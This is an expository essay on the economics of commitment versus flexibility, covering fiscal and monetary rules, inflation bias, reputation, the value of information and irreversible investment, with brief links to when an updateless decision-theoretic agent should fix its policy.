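# Commitment versus flexibility: the economic theory, and what it implies for when an updateless agent should fix its policy

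## What is being traded off, and when the conflict disappears

Commitment versus flexibility is a problem in economics about whether to settle a decision in advance or leave it open until the moment of action. A household or government that decides in advance can shield the decision from temptation and outside pressure, but whoever acts later cannot use what has come to light in the meantime. Most pension systems make this tradeoff on workers' behalf. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2005) observes that these systems in effect impose a minimum level of saving, even on a worker who has good reason to spend more this year. Governments also restrict their own future choices. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Persistent Shocks* (Halac and Yared, 2014) reports that 80 countries had rules limiting deficits, debt or spending in 2009, up from 7 in 1990.

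Commitment here means removing some future choices, as Amador and colleagues define it. A penalty heavy enough to deter a choice has much the same effect as removing it. Discretion, or flexibility, leaves the choice to whoever decides later, with the information they have then. Stokey (2003) writes in *"Rules vs. Discretion" after Twenty-five Years*, "Rules imply commitment, while discretion implies its absence." A government that announces a target it can drop at will has not committed to it and still has discretion, even if concern for its reputation keeps it to the target.

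Economists distinguish between judging an arrangement ex ante, before the relevant information arrives, and judging it ex post, afterwards. Much of the difficulty comes from arrangements that look right ex ante and wrong ex post, or the reverse.

### A two-state example

Suppose somebody will carry out one of two acts, A or B, tomorrow, and a planner must arrange today how the choice will be made. The world will be in one of two states, and the planner's prior (the probabilities held before the evidence comes in) is one half for each. The payoffs are as follows.

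| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Act A | 1 | −2 |
| Act B | 0 | 1 |

A is right in state 1 and B in state 2, but taking A by mistake does far more damage than taking B by mistake. A planner who has to fix a single act today will therefore choose B, which is worth 0.5 on average, compared with −0.5 for A.

Tomorrow's decision-maker will see which state has occurred. Economists often call her the later self, even when she is a successor or an employee. In state 1 she takes A, as she should. In state 2 she should take B, but with probability d she gives in and takes A. Discretion is then worth ½ × 1 + ½ × [(1 − d) × 1 + d × (−2)] = 1 − 1.5d. If d is zero, the planner gets 1, the full value of knowing the state. If d is one, the later self always takes A, so the planner gets −0.5, the same as from binding her to A. Binding her to B is better than discretion once d exceeds one third.

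That threshold also depends on the payoffs and on how likely each state is. Write p for the probability of state 1, g for what A gains over B there (1 in the example), and l for what A loses against B in state 2 (3 in the example). Discretion is better than binding to B when p × g is greater than (1 − p) × d × l. If the probability of state 1 falls from one half to one tenth, the error rate the planner can tolerate falls from 33 percent to just under 4 percent. Two planners who agree on how weak-willed the later self is can therefore disagree about whether to bind her, because they differ on how often her information would matter.

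A third arrangement would beat both. The planner could bind the later self to do A in state 1 and B in state 2. Economists call this a state-contingent plan, a rule fixed in advance that prescribes an act for every circumstance that may arise. It is worth 1, whatever the value of d. It is full commitment, since the later self has no choice left, but it still uses all the information about the state. Kydland and Prescott (1977) deal with uncertainty this way in a footnote to *Rules Rather than Discretion*, where the planner chooses functions of whatever people will be able to observe instead of fixed acts.

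But the rule can be enforced only if somebody other than the later self can tell which state has occurred. If her report is the only evidence, a tempted later self in state 2 will report state 1 and take A, and the rule will yield 1 − 1.5d, the same as discretion.

### Two conditions for a real trade-off

In Halac and Yared's model, a planner wants to restrain a government that likes to overspend but knows best how urgent the spending is. The planner faces a trade-off only if the government has both private information, meaning facts that it knows and nobody else can verify, and a bias, meaning a gap between the act it wants and the act the planner would want in the same state. Without private information, the planner could reach the best possible outcome by giving the government no discretion and tying it to the efficient path of spending. Without bias, the planner could reach the same outcome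 by leaving every choice to the government. In the two-state example, outside verification removes the conflict for any d, and a d of zero removes it without verification.

On one of the readings that Halac and Yared offer, the state can be "private" even though everybody may be able to see it, because the body that makes the rules cannot verify it afterwards. No fiscal rule can then depend on the state. A clause permitting extra spending "when the need is truly urgent" is hard to enforce, even when most people would agree that the need is urgent.

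Outsiders can check some facts, but only at a cost. In a later paper, *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, Halac and Yared find that if audits are cheap enough, the best arrangement leaves the agent free up to a threshold and, when the threshold constrains her severely enough, lets her request an audit and then take the efficient action. In the example, the rule could similarly prescribe B unless the later self calls for an inspection, at cost c, that confirms state 1. She has no reason to call for one in state 2, because it wouldn't confirm state 1, so the arrangement is worth 1 − 0.5c. This is more than binding her to B is worth if c is below 1, and more than discretion is worth if c is below 3d.

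Even when both conditions hold, the conflict can vanish. *Random Cap* (Jia 2026) gives a case where the agent's favourite action equals the state, either 0.5 or 1, and the planner's is 0.1 lower. If the planner permits only 0.4 and 0.9, the agent picks 0.4 in the low state, because it is closer to 0.5, and 0.9 in the high state. The planner gets the ideal action in both states without observing the state. Amador and colleagues prove something similar for a saver whose need for money can take two values, provided the temptation is mild. Their result fails once needs vary continuously, since a tempted saver can then always pass for someone with a slightly greater need. So the two conditions are necessary for a conflict but not sufficient. The bias must also be large compared with the distance between neighbouring states, or, as with A and B, there must be no intermediate acts to offer.

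### Where the later disagreement comes from

The example uses the probability d in place of an explanation of why the later self goes wrong. The literature offers three quite different explanations. It helps to start with the case in which nothing goes wrong.

Knowing more than the planner did does not by itself put a later self in conflict with the planner. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, restate a standard result for a decision-maker who has a single prior and revises it by Bayes' rule, the textbook formula for adjusting probabilities to evidence. After seeing the data, she will still want to follow the decision rule she rated best beforehand. The expected value of a decision rule is a weighted sum with one term for each possible observation, and each term contains only the act that follows that observation. Maximising the sum therefore means maximising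 every term, and the later self faces only the term for the observation she has made. The result assumes that preferences stay fixed, that beliefs change by Bayes' rule, and that what the agent would do after one observation does not affect what happens after another. If any of these assumptions fails, the plan may suffer from what economists call time inconsistency, meaning that it was best when made but the planner no longer wants to carry it out when the time comes.

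**Changed preferences.** In the model of Amador and colleagues, the planner values present consumption c and future consumption k by θU(c) + W(k), where θ measures how badly the person needs money now. The later self maximises θU(c) + βW(k), where β is below 1. This discount on the future is called present bias. The two agree about θ and disagree only about β. Present bias can arise without weakness of will. Halac and Yared cite a theorem of Jackson and Yariv which shows that when citizens' preferences differ, any method of combining them that respects unanimity and has no dictator will be time-inconsistent, even if every citizen is time-consistent. They also mention a simpler cause, which is that politicians who may soon lose office put extra weight on money they can spend while they hold it.

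**Other people's expectations.** Kydland and Prescott showed that a government can have reason to abandon its plan even when everyone shares the same preferences and those preferences never change. In their simplest example, society would rather have no houses on a flood plain, but once houses are built, it makes sense to protect them with dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build, and the government then pays for the levees. Each decision is the best one available at the time. The third assumption fails here because the government's expected response to houses helps determine whether any are built. According to Stokey, this problem requires that expectations about future policy shape what people do now, and that their choices affect others besides themselves. A wiser or kinder successor would not solve it, because even a perfectly benevolent government faces the same incentives.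 A law against building on the plain would prevent the problem. It would sacrifice no flexibility unless the government will later know something about the site that the law cannot take into account.

**Changed beliefs.** Epstein, Noor and Sandroni (2008), in *Non-Bayesian updating*, model a person whose tastes never change but who reads evidence differently once it arrives. Before seeing a signal, she thinks it would justify a probability p. When she sees it, she is drawn to a different probability, q, and acts on the compromise αp + (1 − α)q, where α measures how well she resists q. In the two-state example, A is the better act only if state 1 has a probability above 0.75. Suppose a signal should put that probability at 0.6, but she is inclined to read it as 0.9. If α is one third, she acts on 0.8 and takes A, where the planner would have wanted B. In this model, a person wants to bind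 herself if and only if she departs from Bayes' rule.

The conflict can also arise when there is no single prior to update. Many statisticians choose rules by their worst-case performance, and Lim and Park show that such rules often prescribe acts that a reasonable person would want to abandon after seeing the data. Their example is a drug regulator that publishes its conditions for approval and then rejects a drug that meets them all.

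The right remedy depends on whether procrastination comes from present bias or from optimism. Brunnermeier, Papakonstantinou and Parker, in *Optimal Time-Inconsistent Beliefs*, derive procrastination and a role for commitment from optimism alone. An experiment reported in *Why Do We Procrastinate* (2020) ruled out present bias as the only source of inconsistent behaviour, and its results were consistent with the hypothesis that people underestimate future demands on their time. That would help explain why few people accept commitment devices when offered them, because an optimist does not expect to need one. It also suggests that reminding people of their own past choices might partly substitute for a binding rule. More information would not help in the flood plain case, because everyone there already foresees what will happen.

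### How much to bind, and when

The planner must decide when to settle the later self's freedom, as well as how much to leave. Take the example again with d at one half, so that binding to B today is worth 0.5 and discretion 0.25. Suppose that tomorrow morning, before the later self takes over, the planner will learn something that moves the probability of state 1 to either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chances. If it moves to 0.1, the planner binds the later self to B and expects 0.9. If it moves to 0.9, the planner does better to leave the choice open and expects 0.85. Waiting is therefore worth 0.875 on average, compared with 0.5 for binding today. But the later self might take over before the planner has acted, and the outcome would then be unrestricted discretion, worth 0.25. On these numbers, waiting is still better unless the chance of that exceeds 60 percent.

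If the planner could describe the morning's news in advance, and outsiders could check it, a plan made today with a clause for each possibility would secure the same 0.875 at no risk. Delay is therefore useful only when the news could not have been written into the plan.

Binding early can have advantages that don't depend on how tightly the rule binds. Halac and Yared compare a fiscal rule fixed once, at the outset, with a rule that the government resets each period before it learns how urgent its needs are. When needs in one period reveal nothing about needs in the next, the two rules are the same. When needs persist, the rules differ, because under a rule fixed at the outset, high spending today can lead to excessively lax limits tomorrow. Those limits would be worst for a government whose needs are actually low, since its needs will probably be low tomorrow too, so the prospect of them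 discourages it from overspending now. A government free to reset the rule would never keep the excessively lax limits, so they could not deter overspending.

An updateless agent is the extreme case of early commitment. The idea goes back to Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). The agent chooses the policy, a full mapping from possible observations to actions, that is best according to its prior, and it follows that policy even after observations that make the prescribed act look bad. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* notes that in ordinary problems this leads to the same behaviour as updating first and choosing afterwards. The two differ in cases such as counterfactual mugging, where the payoff depends on what the agent would have done had it observed something else. An updateless agent does respond to evidence, but only in the ways that looked best under its prior, so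 it matters a great deal how much the agent knew when it fixed the policy.

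## The case for binding in advance: policy that others anticipate

People build on flood plains because they expect the government to protect them. Economists were slow to see such expectations as a reason for a government to bind itself. Fischer (1988), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Monetary Policy*, points out a logical weakness in the older case for monetary rules. If a rule would stabilise the economy, a central bank with discretion could follow it and remain free to change course when the rule stopped working, so on this reasoning a binding rule offered no advantage.

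Kydland and Prescott showed in 1977 that the reasoning fails when people anticipate policy, even if the government knows how large the effects of its actions will be and when they will arrive. Milton Friedman's 1948 argument for rules, by contrast, relied on governments knowing too little about those effects.

Patents are one of Kydland and Prescott's examples. Suppose an invention costs 60 to develop and is worth 100 to society if anyone may copy it. Under a patent, high prices reduce that value to 80, of which the inventor collects 70. A government that waits until the invention exists to decide will cancel the patent, because 100 is more than 80. An inventor who anticipates this expects to lose her 60, so she invents nothing. If the government can bind itself to honour the patent, she develops the invention, and society gains 20 after costs. Kydland and Prescott remark that few people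 would seriously propose deciding on patents after the invention exists. Economists ask instead how long a patent should last, weighing the incentive to invent against the cost of monopoly prices.

They thought the energy policy of their day ignored the same point. Some people wanted to tax away the "excessive" profits of oil companies, and argued correctly that this could not affect investments already made. But companies that expected more such taxes would invest less in new supplies.

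### Why an economy is not a machine

Kydland and Prescott argued that governments could not use optimal control theory, the mathematics of steering a system over time, when people forecast policy rationally. They had set out to show the opposite. Control theory suits a system whose present state depends only on past and present decisions, such as a rocket in flight. But a firm's investment now also depends on the taxes it expects next year.

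In their two-period model, people choose x in the first period and the government chooses z in the second. A government that waits until the second period takes x as given, because people have already chosen it, and considers only the later effects of z. A government that settles z in advance also has to count how z affects society through x. This effect is how much x changes when people expect a different z, multiplied by how much a change in x is worth to society. Waiting therefore leads to the best policy only if one of these two factors is zero.

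These factors correspond to Stokey's two conditions, that expected policy shapes what people do now and that what they do affects others. The second condition matters because if the inventor received the whole benefit of her work and bore the whole cost, she would already do the right amount of it, and the government would have nothing to gain by influencing her. When others benefit too, the government is tempted to promise a reward and then withhold it. Everyone might be better off if the government could fool them all, but people who understand its incentives won't believe the promise. Stokey adds that although households in these models have identical tastes, their interests partly conflict, because each would like the others to make the sacrifice.

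A government that keeps learning from data can still run into this problem. Kydland and Prescott simulated one that uses a tax credit to steady investment. In each round, economists estimate how firms invest, the government chooses the best credit policy given those estimates, and firms adapt to the new policy, so the economists have to estimate again. In one simulation, the economy became steadier over the first two rounds but performed worse after the third, and the process settled on a policy that was worse than leaving the credit alone. The difference was roughly equivalent to missing every target by 10 percent. In another simulation, the process never settled, and the swings grew with each round.

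Kydland and Prescott wanted rules simple enough that everyone would notice a breach, and suggested that changes to monetary and fiscal rules take effect only two years after Congress passes them. With that much notice, a government can hardly exploit decisions that people have already made.

### Where the inflation bias comes from

The best-known application is to inflation. Kydland and Prescott sketched it, and *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon, 1981) developed it into an explanation of why inflation was so high. The version here uses output instead of unemployment.

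Measure output, y, from its natural level, the level at which it settles when inflation turns out as people expected. Workers and firms agree on wages in advance, on the basis of expected inflation πᵉ. If actual inflation π is higher, prices rise faster than wages and firms produce more:

y = π − πᵉ

Society dislikes inflation, and would like output to be at a level k above the natural one. Its loss is

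L = π² + λ(y − k)²

where λ is the weight it puts on output. Barro and Gordon give a reason for k to be positive. Income taxes and unemployment benefits discourage work, so people produce less than would be best for society as a whole. The central bank has exactly the same loss function as the public.

With discretion, the bank chooses inflation after wages are in place, so it treats πᵉ as fixed. A little more inflation costs it 2π at the margin and gains it 2λ(k − y). Setting the two equal gives

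π = λ(k + πᵉ)/(1 + λ)

Take λ = k = 1. If people expect no inflation, the bank chooses inflation of 0.5. Output rises by 0.5, and the loss is 0.5, compared with 1 under zero inflation. But people who understand the bank's position will not expect zero. If they expect 0.5, it will choose 0.75, and if they expect 0.75, it will choose 0.875. The bank does what they expect only when they expect 1. In general, putting π = πᵉ in the formula gives inflation of λk, which economists call the inflation bias. Nobody is surprised, so output stays at its natural level. The loss is λ(1 + λ)k², or 2 in the example, whereas a binding rule of zero inflation would have kept it at 1.

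The bank cannot reduce its loss by suddenly lowering inflation. If people expected inflation of 1 and it chose zero, output would fall by 1 and the loss would rise to 4. This is why Barro and Gordon say that urging a central bank with discretion to keep prices stable is like "advising firms to produce more output with given inputs".

Policymakers are tempted to create surprise inflation for revenue as well as output. In a second paper, *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, Barro and Gordon (1983) treat it as a tax on people who already hold money or government bonds. The US public debt was about $1 trillion in 1981, so each extra percentage point of unexpected inflation reduced its real value by about $10 billion, roughly what the government earned in a year from creating money. Linking bonds to the price level would remove this gain, and their first paper describes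 such indexing as a form of long-term commitment. But indexing might also make inflation less painful, which would make the central bank readier to create it.

### A rigid rule compared with discretion

So far the bank has known nothing that wage setters did not know. Suppose now that a shock ε strikes after they have agreed on wages but before the bank acts, so that

y = π − πᵉ + ε

The shock averages zero and has variance σ². A bank with discretion now chooses π = λk − λε/(1 + λ), and output is ε/(1 + λ). If λ is 1, the bank offsets half of every shock. A shock that would have reduced output by 2 reduces it by 1, but inflation is one point higher. A bank bound to zero inflation cannot offset any of the shock.

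Viegi (2012), in *The Barro-Gordon Model*, derives the expected losses step by step. In the notation used here they are

Discretion: λ(1 + λ)k² + λσ²/(1 + λ)

Zero-inflation rule: λk² + λσ²

The rule saves λ²k² by removing the bias, and costs λ²σ²/(1 + λ) by leaving shocks unabsorbed. It is therefore better exactly when

σ² < (1 + λ)k²

With λ = k = 1, the threshold is 2. The table shows expected losses at one variance below the threshold and one above it, including the losses under a rule that depends on the shock.

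| | σ² = 1 | σ² = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Discretion | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Zero-inflation rule | 2 | 4 |
| Rule contingent on ε | 1.5 | 2.5 |

In this model, a society that cares more about output has less reason to choose discretion, even though discretion steadies output. A higher λ makes stabilisation more valuable, but it increases the damage from the bias faster, so the threshold for discretion rises.

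The contingent rule prescribes π = −λε/(1 + λ). It absorbs shocks just as discretion does, but it keeps average inflation at zero, so people expect zero. Its expected loss is λk² + λσ²/(1 + λ), which is less than the loss from either alternative whenever there are both shocks and a temptation to inflate.

Such a rule would be hard to keep. Suppose the shock is +1. If the bank did nothing, inflation would be zero and output would be on target, so the loss would be zero. Yet the rule prescribes inflation of −0.5, which lowers output to 0.5 and raises the loss to 0.5. Barro and Gordon find the same feature in their second model and say that the policymaker has to "bite the bullet". If the bank inflated after bad shocks but did nothing after good ones, people would come to expect inflation on average, and inflating after a bad shock would then raise output by less.

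The rule also requires somebody outside the bank to verify ε. According to Fischer, one of the strongest arguments for discretion is that some contingencies can't be foreseen or described in a rule. For such shocks, the choice is between rigidity, discretion, and any compromise that can be found between them. Later proposals to cap inflation, or to appoint a central banker who dislikes it more than the public does, are attempts at such a compromise.

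### Reputation in place of a rule

A central bank deals with the same public year after year, so it may keep its word for fear of losing their trust. In the example without shocks, breaking a promise of zero inflation reduces the bank's loss this year from 1 to 0.5. If people respond by expecting the discretionary rate next year, next year's loss will be 2 instead of 1. Let q be the value the bank puts today on a unit of loss next year. It will keep the promise if q is at least one half. Fischer also considers a public that never trusts the bank again, in which case a q of one third is enough.

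Barro and Gordon's second paper makes reputation less powerful. In their model each point of surprise inflation brings the same benefit b, however many points have gone before, and inflation costs (a/2)π². Discretion leads to inflation of b/a. The gain from breaking a promise of zero inflation is exactly equal to the cost of one year without trust. Since that cost comes later, the bank discounts it, and the promise is not credible. The lowest rate that the bank can credibly promise is

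π = (b/a)(1 − q)/(1 + q)

If discretion would produce 10 percent inflation, a patient central bank with a discount factor of q = 0.9 can credibly keep inflation as low as about 0.5 percent, while one with q = 0.5 can get it no lower than about 3.3 percent. Barro and Gordon expect q to fall in wartime and inflation to rise as a result.

Reputation can therefore largely replace a formal rule, but only if the policymaker is patient. Other things can also undermine it, such as a known end to the relationship. The bank then has no reason to keep its word in the last year, therefore none in the year before, and so on back to the start. Fischer describes later models that soften this result. In these models, if people think the bank might be a type that never inflates, even a bank that would like to inflate may imitate that type until near the end.

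The theory also doesn't determine how long distrust will last. Longer punishments would support lower inflation, but Barro and Gordon admit they cannot say which of the many possible outcomes will occur. Fischer doubts that so many separate wage setters could coordinate on a punishment at all.

The public must also be able to see whether the bank has kept its word. Stokey discusses a model by Atkeson and Kehoe in which the bank can steer either the exchange rate, which everyone observes, or the growth of money, which people can only infer from inflation. A bank that can commit picks whichever gives it closer control of inflation. A bank that relies on reputation may prefer the exchange rate even if it gives somewhat looser control, because with money growth people sometimes mistake bad luck for cheating and lose trust in a bank that kept its word.

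Some governments also do not care about next year. Stokey models a country where farsighted and short-sighted governments alternate at random. If short-sighted governments are common enough, a simple rule is worth having, because it restrains them a great deal and hardly changes what the farsighted ones do.

### Whether central bankers aim too high

The argument depends on k. If k is zero, there is no inflation bias, and a bank with discretion does what the best contingent rule would prescribe, so a rigid rule can only make things worse. Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, has argued that central bankers in practice aim for the natural level and no higher. Mervyn King of the Bank of England made the same assumption in a 1996 paper.

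In *How Should Central Banks Reduce Inflation?*, a commentary on King's paper, McCallum finds this unrealistic. He suggests that Federal Reserve officials would have liked unemployment of 4 to 4.5 percent instead of 5.5 to 6 percent if it had been possible without inflation. But he agrees with King that discretion need not produce a bias. He argues that thoughtful central bankers can see that surprising the public will not work on average, so they do not try, and remain free to respond to shocks. On this view, there is no necessary trade-off between flexibility and commitment.

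Understanding the problem may not be enough to solve it. When people expect zero inflation, the bank in the example still halves its loss by choosing 0.5, and a banker who understands the model knows this. McCallum's banker must be able to stick to a policy even when departing from it would reduce the loss. An updateless agent has that ability by definition, whereas Barro and Gordon assume that policymakers lack it unless an institution or the fear of losing their reputation restrains them. McCallum's earlier paper, *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995), raises a difficulty with using a strict mandate to bind the bank. If public bodies cannot commit themselves, neither can the government that writes and enforces the mandate.

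Aiming for the natural level of output may not remove the bias either. Kiley (2024), in *Monetary Policy, Employment Shortfalls, and the Natural Rate Hypothesis*, studies a bank that doesn't aim above the natural level but minds shortfalls more than booms. In the extreme case λ = 1, booms cause the bank no loss, and suppose the shock is +1 or −1 with equal chances. After a good shock, the bank keeps inflation at zero and lets output rise. After a bad one, it inflates. People therefore expect inflation of one third, and because of this expectation, output falls to two thirds below its natural level in bad times. A bank that minded booms and shortfalls equally would have zero inflation on average and shortfalls of only one half, so the attempt to protect people from recessions makes them deeper.

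A long spell of low inflation also would not prove that central bankers have modest aims or the self-command that McCallum describes. Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues (2024) raise the possibility that central banks do use their discretion, and that political pressure on them to inflate was unusually weak for a few decades. If so, inflation could return when that pressure does, even if central bankers fully understood the problem.

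## The case for waiting: irreversible choices and information still to come

In Kydland and Prescott's examples, governments gain by binding themselves because inventors, house builders and wage setters are trying to predict government policy. A planner whom nobody is trying to predict doesn't have this reason to commit. If her aims will also stay the same, she does best to put off an irreversible choice while useful information is still coming in, as long as she loses little by waiting.

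### Free information and the lone decision-maker

The case for waiting rests on a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Someone who can make a free observation before choosing expects to do at least as well by observing first as by choosing straight away. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a forerunner of the argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician. Frank Ramsey and L. J. Savage also proved versions of the theorem before Good.

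In the two-state example, A is worth 1 in state 1 and −2 in state 2, B is worth 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, and the states are equally likely. A person who chooses now takes B and expects 0.5. Suppose she can first run a free test that identifies the state correctly 80 percent of the time. If it points to state 1, A is worth 0.4 and B only 0.2, so she takes A. If it points to state 2, she takes B, which is then worth 0.8. On average she gets 0.6. If the test were right only 70 percent of the time, she would take B whatever the result and still expect 0.5.

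In general, write e for a possible result, P(e) for its probability, and EU(a | e) for the expected utility of act a after that result. Then

Σ P(e) × max EU(a | e) ≥ max Σ P(e) × EU(a | e)

On the left she picks the best act for each result, while on the right she picks one act for all of them. She could still pick the same act every time on the left, so the left side is at least as large as the right, and it is larger unless one act is best for every result. David Blackwell, another statistician, extended the comparison to better and worse information. If one test is equivalent to another with noise added, every expected-utility maximiser does at least as well with the test without the added noise.

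Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, set out the assumptions behind Good's theorem and then look for cases where they fail. The decision-maker must maximise expected utility and revise her beliefs by Bayes' rule. The observation must use up no money, time or opportunities, and it must not change how well any of the acts would turn out. The theorem therefore does not apply where other people react to the news. For instance, once everyone knows whose house has burned down, its owner can no longer insure it.

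One of their counterexamples involves an unmarked clock with a single hand, which may point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. An agent who glances at the clock can narrow the position to three numbers, the true one and the one on either side. She can buy either of two bets for 60 cents, one paying a dollar if the number is odd and the other if it is even. Without looking, she would decline both. If she looks when the hand is at 53, then 52, 53 and 54 remain possible. Two of these are even, so she bets on even and loses. She loses in the same way wherever the hand points. She could avoid the loss by reasoning that the true number is always the middle one, but Ahmed and Salow argue that someone with imprecise eyesight may not know exactly which three numbers her glance has left open.

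Their other counterexample involves people who put extra value on certainty. Many prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million, yet prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. This combination violates expected utility theory. Someone with these preferences may want to refuse a free hint about the draw, because it could lead her to abandon the choice she now prefers. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that the theorem also fails for people whose beliefs are too vague to express as exact probabilities.

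Ahmed and Salow defend the safer principle that you should make your act depend on the answer to a question whenever you can do so for free. This does not require learning the answer. Someone betting on a coin could program a computer to choose the bet based on the coin's metal, and never find out which metal it was. A state-contingent plan works the same way, so the argument for waiting applies only to news that a planner cannot write into a rule.

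### Acts that nobody can undo

McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, imagine a government that plans to build a canal through Everglades National Park. Building it would damage the ecology beyond repair, but the government can still build next year if it waits. So building now has to be better than both never building and building later.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, developed this argument for conservation, as did Claude Henry the same year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates Arrow and Fisher's model with two periods and a tract of land. Suppose developing a valley is worth 5 now and 5 later. Leaving it wild is worth 4 now and either 9 or 0 later, with equal probability. The government will learn which before the second period begins.

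Development looks better in both periods, since 5 is more than 4 and also more than 4.5, the average of 9 and 0. A government that ignores what it will learn compares 10 for developing now with 4 + 5 = 9 for developing later, and develops now. But a government that leaves the valley wild in the first period can keep it wild in the second if that turns out to be worth 9, and develop it for 5 if not. The second period is then worth 7 on average, and the whole plan is worth 4 + 7 = 11, so the government should wait.

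The gain from learning is E[max(D, W)] − max(E[D], E[W]), where D and W are the later values of development and wilderness. Here it is 7 − 5 = 2, and the government gives up only 1 in the first period to get it. Economists call this gain quasi-option value. It can't be negative, for the same reason that free information can't hurt in Good's theorem, and it doesn't depend on risk aversion. As the OECD points out, it requires a chance to learn more, as well as uncertainty and irreversibility.

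Economists agree about all-or-nothing choices like this one, but have disagreed about choices of degree. A firm that has to buy machines before it knows the price of its product, but can hire workers later, may buy more machines if it expects to learn the price before hiring. In 1980, Larry Epstein treated such cases as exceptions to the irreversibility effect. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the effect holds much more widely. They define it as a shift, caused by the prospect of learning, towards the choice that leaves the firm the most room to respond, which may not be the smallest investment.

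### The factory

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, works through the same problem for a firm. The figures here are double his and match those in the textbook he later wrote with Avinash Dixit. A widget factory costs 1,600 and produces one widget a year forever, at no running cost. Widgets sell for 200 this year. Next year the price will move to 300 or 100, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10 percent.

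The expected price is 200 in every year, so a factory built now would bring in revenue with a present value of 2,200, for a profit of 600. The usual business-school rule is to invest whenever this profit is positive. But if the firm waits a year, it can see whether the price has risen and build only if it has. The factory would then be worth 3,300, for a profit of 1,700. The expected profit from waiting is half of that, discounted by a year, or 773.

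| | Price rises to 300 | Price falls to 100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 1,600 | −400 | 600 |
| Wait, and build only if the price rises | 1,545 | 0 | 773 |

The firm should wait unless it is more than 88 percent sure that the price will rise, or the factory costs less than about 1,283. This result depends on irreversibility. If the firm could resell the factory next year for more than 1,480, it would do better to build now and sell if the price fell.

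Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, turns the comparison into a rule that a firm should invest now only if the cost of delay exceeds the chance that the coming news will reveal the investment to be a mistake, multiplied by the size of that mistake. Delaying the factory for a year costs 54.5, which is 200 in lost revenue less 145.5 saved by paying later. If the price falls, a firm that has already built will own a factory worth 1,100 that cost it 1,600. That loss of 500 is worth 454.5 when discounted to today, and the chance of it is one half, so the expected loss is 227.3. Waiting is therefore better by about 173.

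Fisher shows that the valley and the factory pose the same problem, but economists have used "option value" for two different figures, which Traeger (2014) distinguishes in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*. In the factory example, one is the firm's gain from learning, given that it waits, which is 227.3. The other is its gain from waiting after subtracting the cost of delay, which is 173.

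Bernanke's rule does not depend on how good the good outcome is. If the price might rise to 500 instead of 300, building now would be worth 1,600 and waiting 1,773, so the difference would still be 173. If the price might fall to 50 instead of 100, the difference would grow to 423. Bernanke called this the bad news principle. Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke’s “Bad News Principle”*, explains that once good news arrives, the firm collects the same revenue whether it invested early or late, so it cancels out of the comparison.

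Maoz concludes that a regulation that reduces only profits above the level at which firms would invest anyway makes a project less valuable but does not delay it. This bears on Kydland and Prescott's warning about taxing the "excessive" profits of oil companies. By this reasoning, a tax on very high oil profits would reduce what companies pay for the right to drill, but might not affect when they drill.

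Bernanke's rule also implies that uncertainty is no reason to wait if nobody expects to resolve it soon. He illustrates the rule with a country that imports energy and faces a new exporters' cartel. Investors can build machines that use energy or machines that save it, but they do not know how long the cartel will last. They may build neither until its future becomes clearer, even though both kinds seem to be better investments than holding on to their resources.

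### Volatile values and higher thresholds

In most markets there is always more news to come. McDonald and Siegel let the value of a project rise and fall at random indefinitely, and work out how high it should be before a firm invests. If the value has no trend and investors are neutral towards risk, the firm should invest once the value reaches ε/(ε − 1) times the cost, where ε is the number above 1 that satisfies

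½σ²ε(ε − 1) = r

Here r is the interest rate and σ² is the variance of the yearly percentage change in value. The table gives the resulting threshold as a multiple of the cost.

| Variance | r = 2% | r = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.00 | 1.56 |
| 0.04 | 2.62 | 1.86 |
| 0.10 | 4.27 | 2.62 |

The stock market has a variance of about 0.04. At an interest rate of 2 percent, a firm whose project is that volatile should wait to invest until the project is worth more than two and a half times its cost.

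Volatility makes the right to invest more valuable and also makes firms slower to use it. Pindyck thinks this helps explain why oil companies paid more than ever for offshore leases in the mid-1980s but spent less on developing them, at a time when oil prices had fallen and become harder to predict. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* compares the theory with decisions by Canadian copper mines to add capacity. The theory accounts well for the size and timing of these investments, and the test rejects the rule of investing whenever the present value is positive.

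### What waiting costs

The most obvious cost of waiting is the income the project would have earned in the meantime. In Pindyck's example of an apartment building, an investor loses more by waiting when more of the return comes from rent and less from a rising price.

Opportunities can also disappear. A patent or mineral lease may run out, or a competitor may enter a market with room for only one firm. The widget firm should still wait if there is a 20 percent chance of losing its opportunity during the year, but not if the chance is 25 percent. In McDonald and Siegel's model, a constant risk that the project suddenly becomes worthless has the same effect as a higher interest rate. With an interest rate of 2 percent and a variance of 0.04, such a risk of 3 percent a year lowers the threshold from 2.62 to 1.86 times the cost.

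Waiting has a further drawback when somebody else will make the later choice. Suppose the founder of a charity can dedicate its endowment today to a cause worth 10 by her standards, or leave the decision to the trustees in office twenty years from now. The trustees will know more by then, and if they share her aims they could achieve 16. There is a one in four chance that they will have other aims and spend the money on something worth only 4 to her. The expected value of waiting is 0.75 × 16 + 0.25 × 4 = 13, which is more than 10, so she should wait.

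Now suppose the future trustees will have wider powers. Those who share her aims could achieve 18, but the others could do things worth −16 to her. Waiting is then worth only 9.5, so she should dedicate the money today. Extra options would always help a successor who shared her aims, but here they are a reason to act now, because the harm they add, weighted by the chance of drift, is greater than the good they add, weighted by the chance of no drift.

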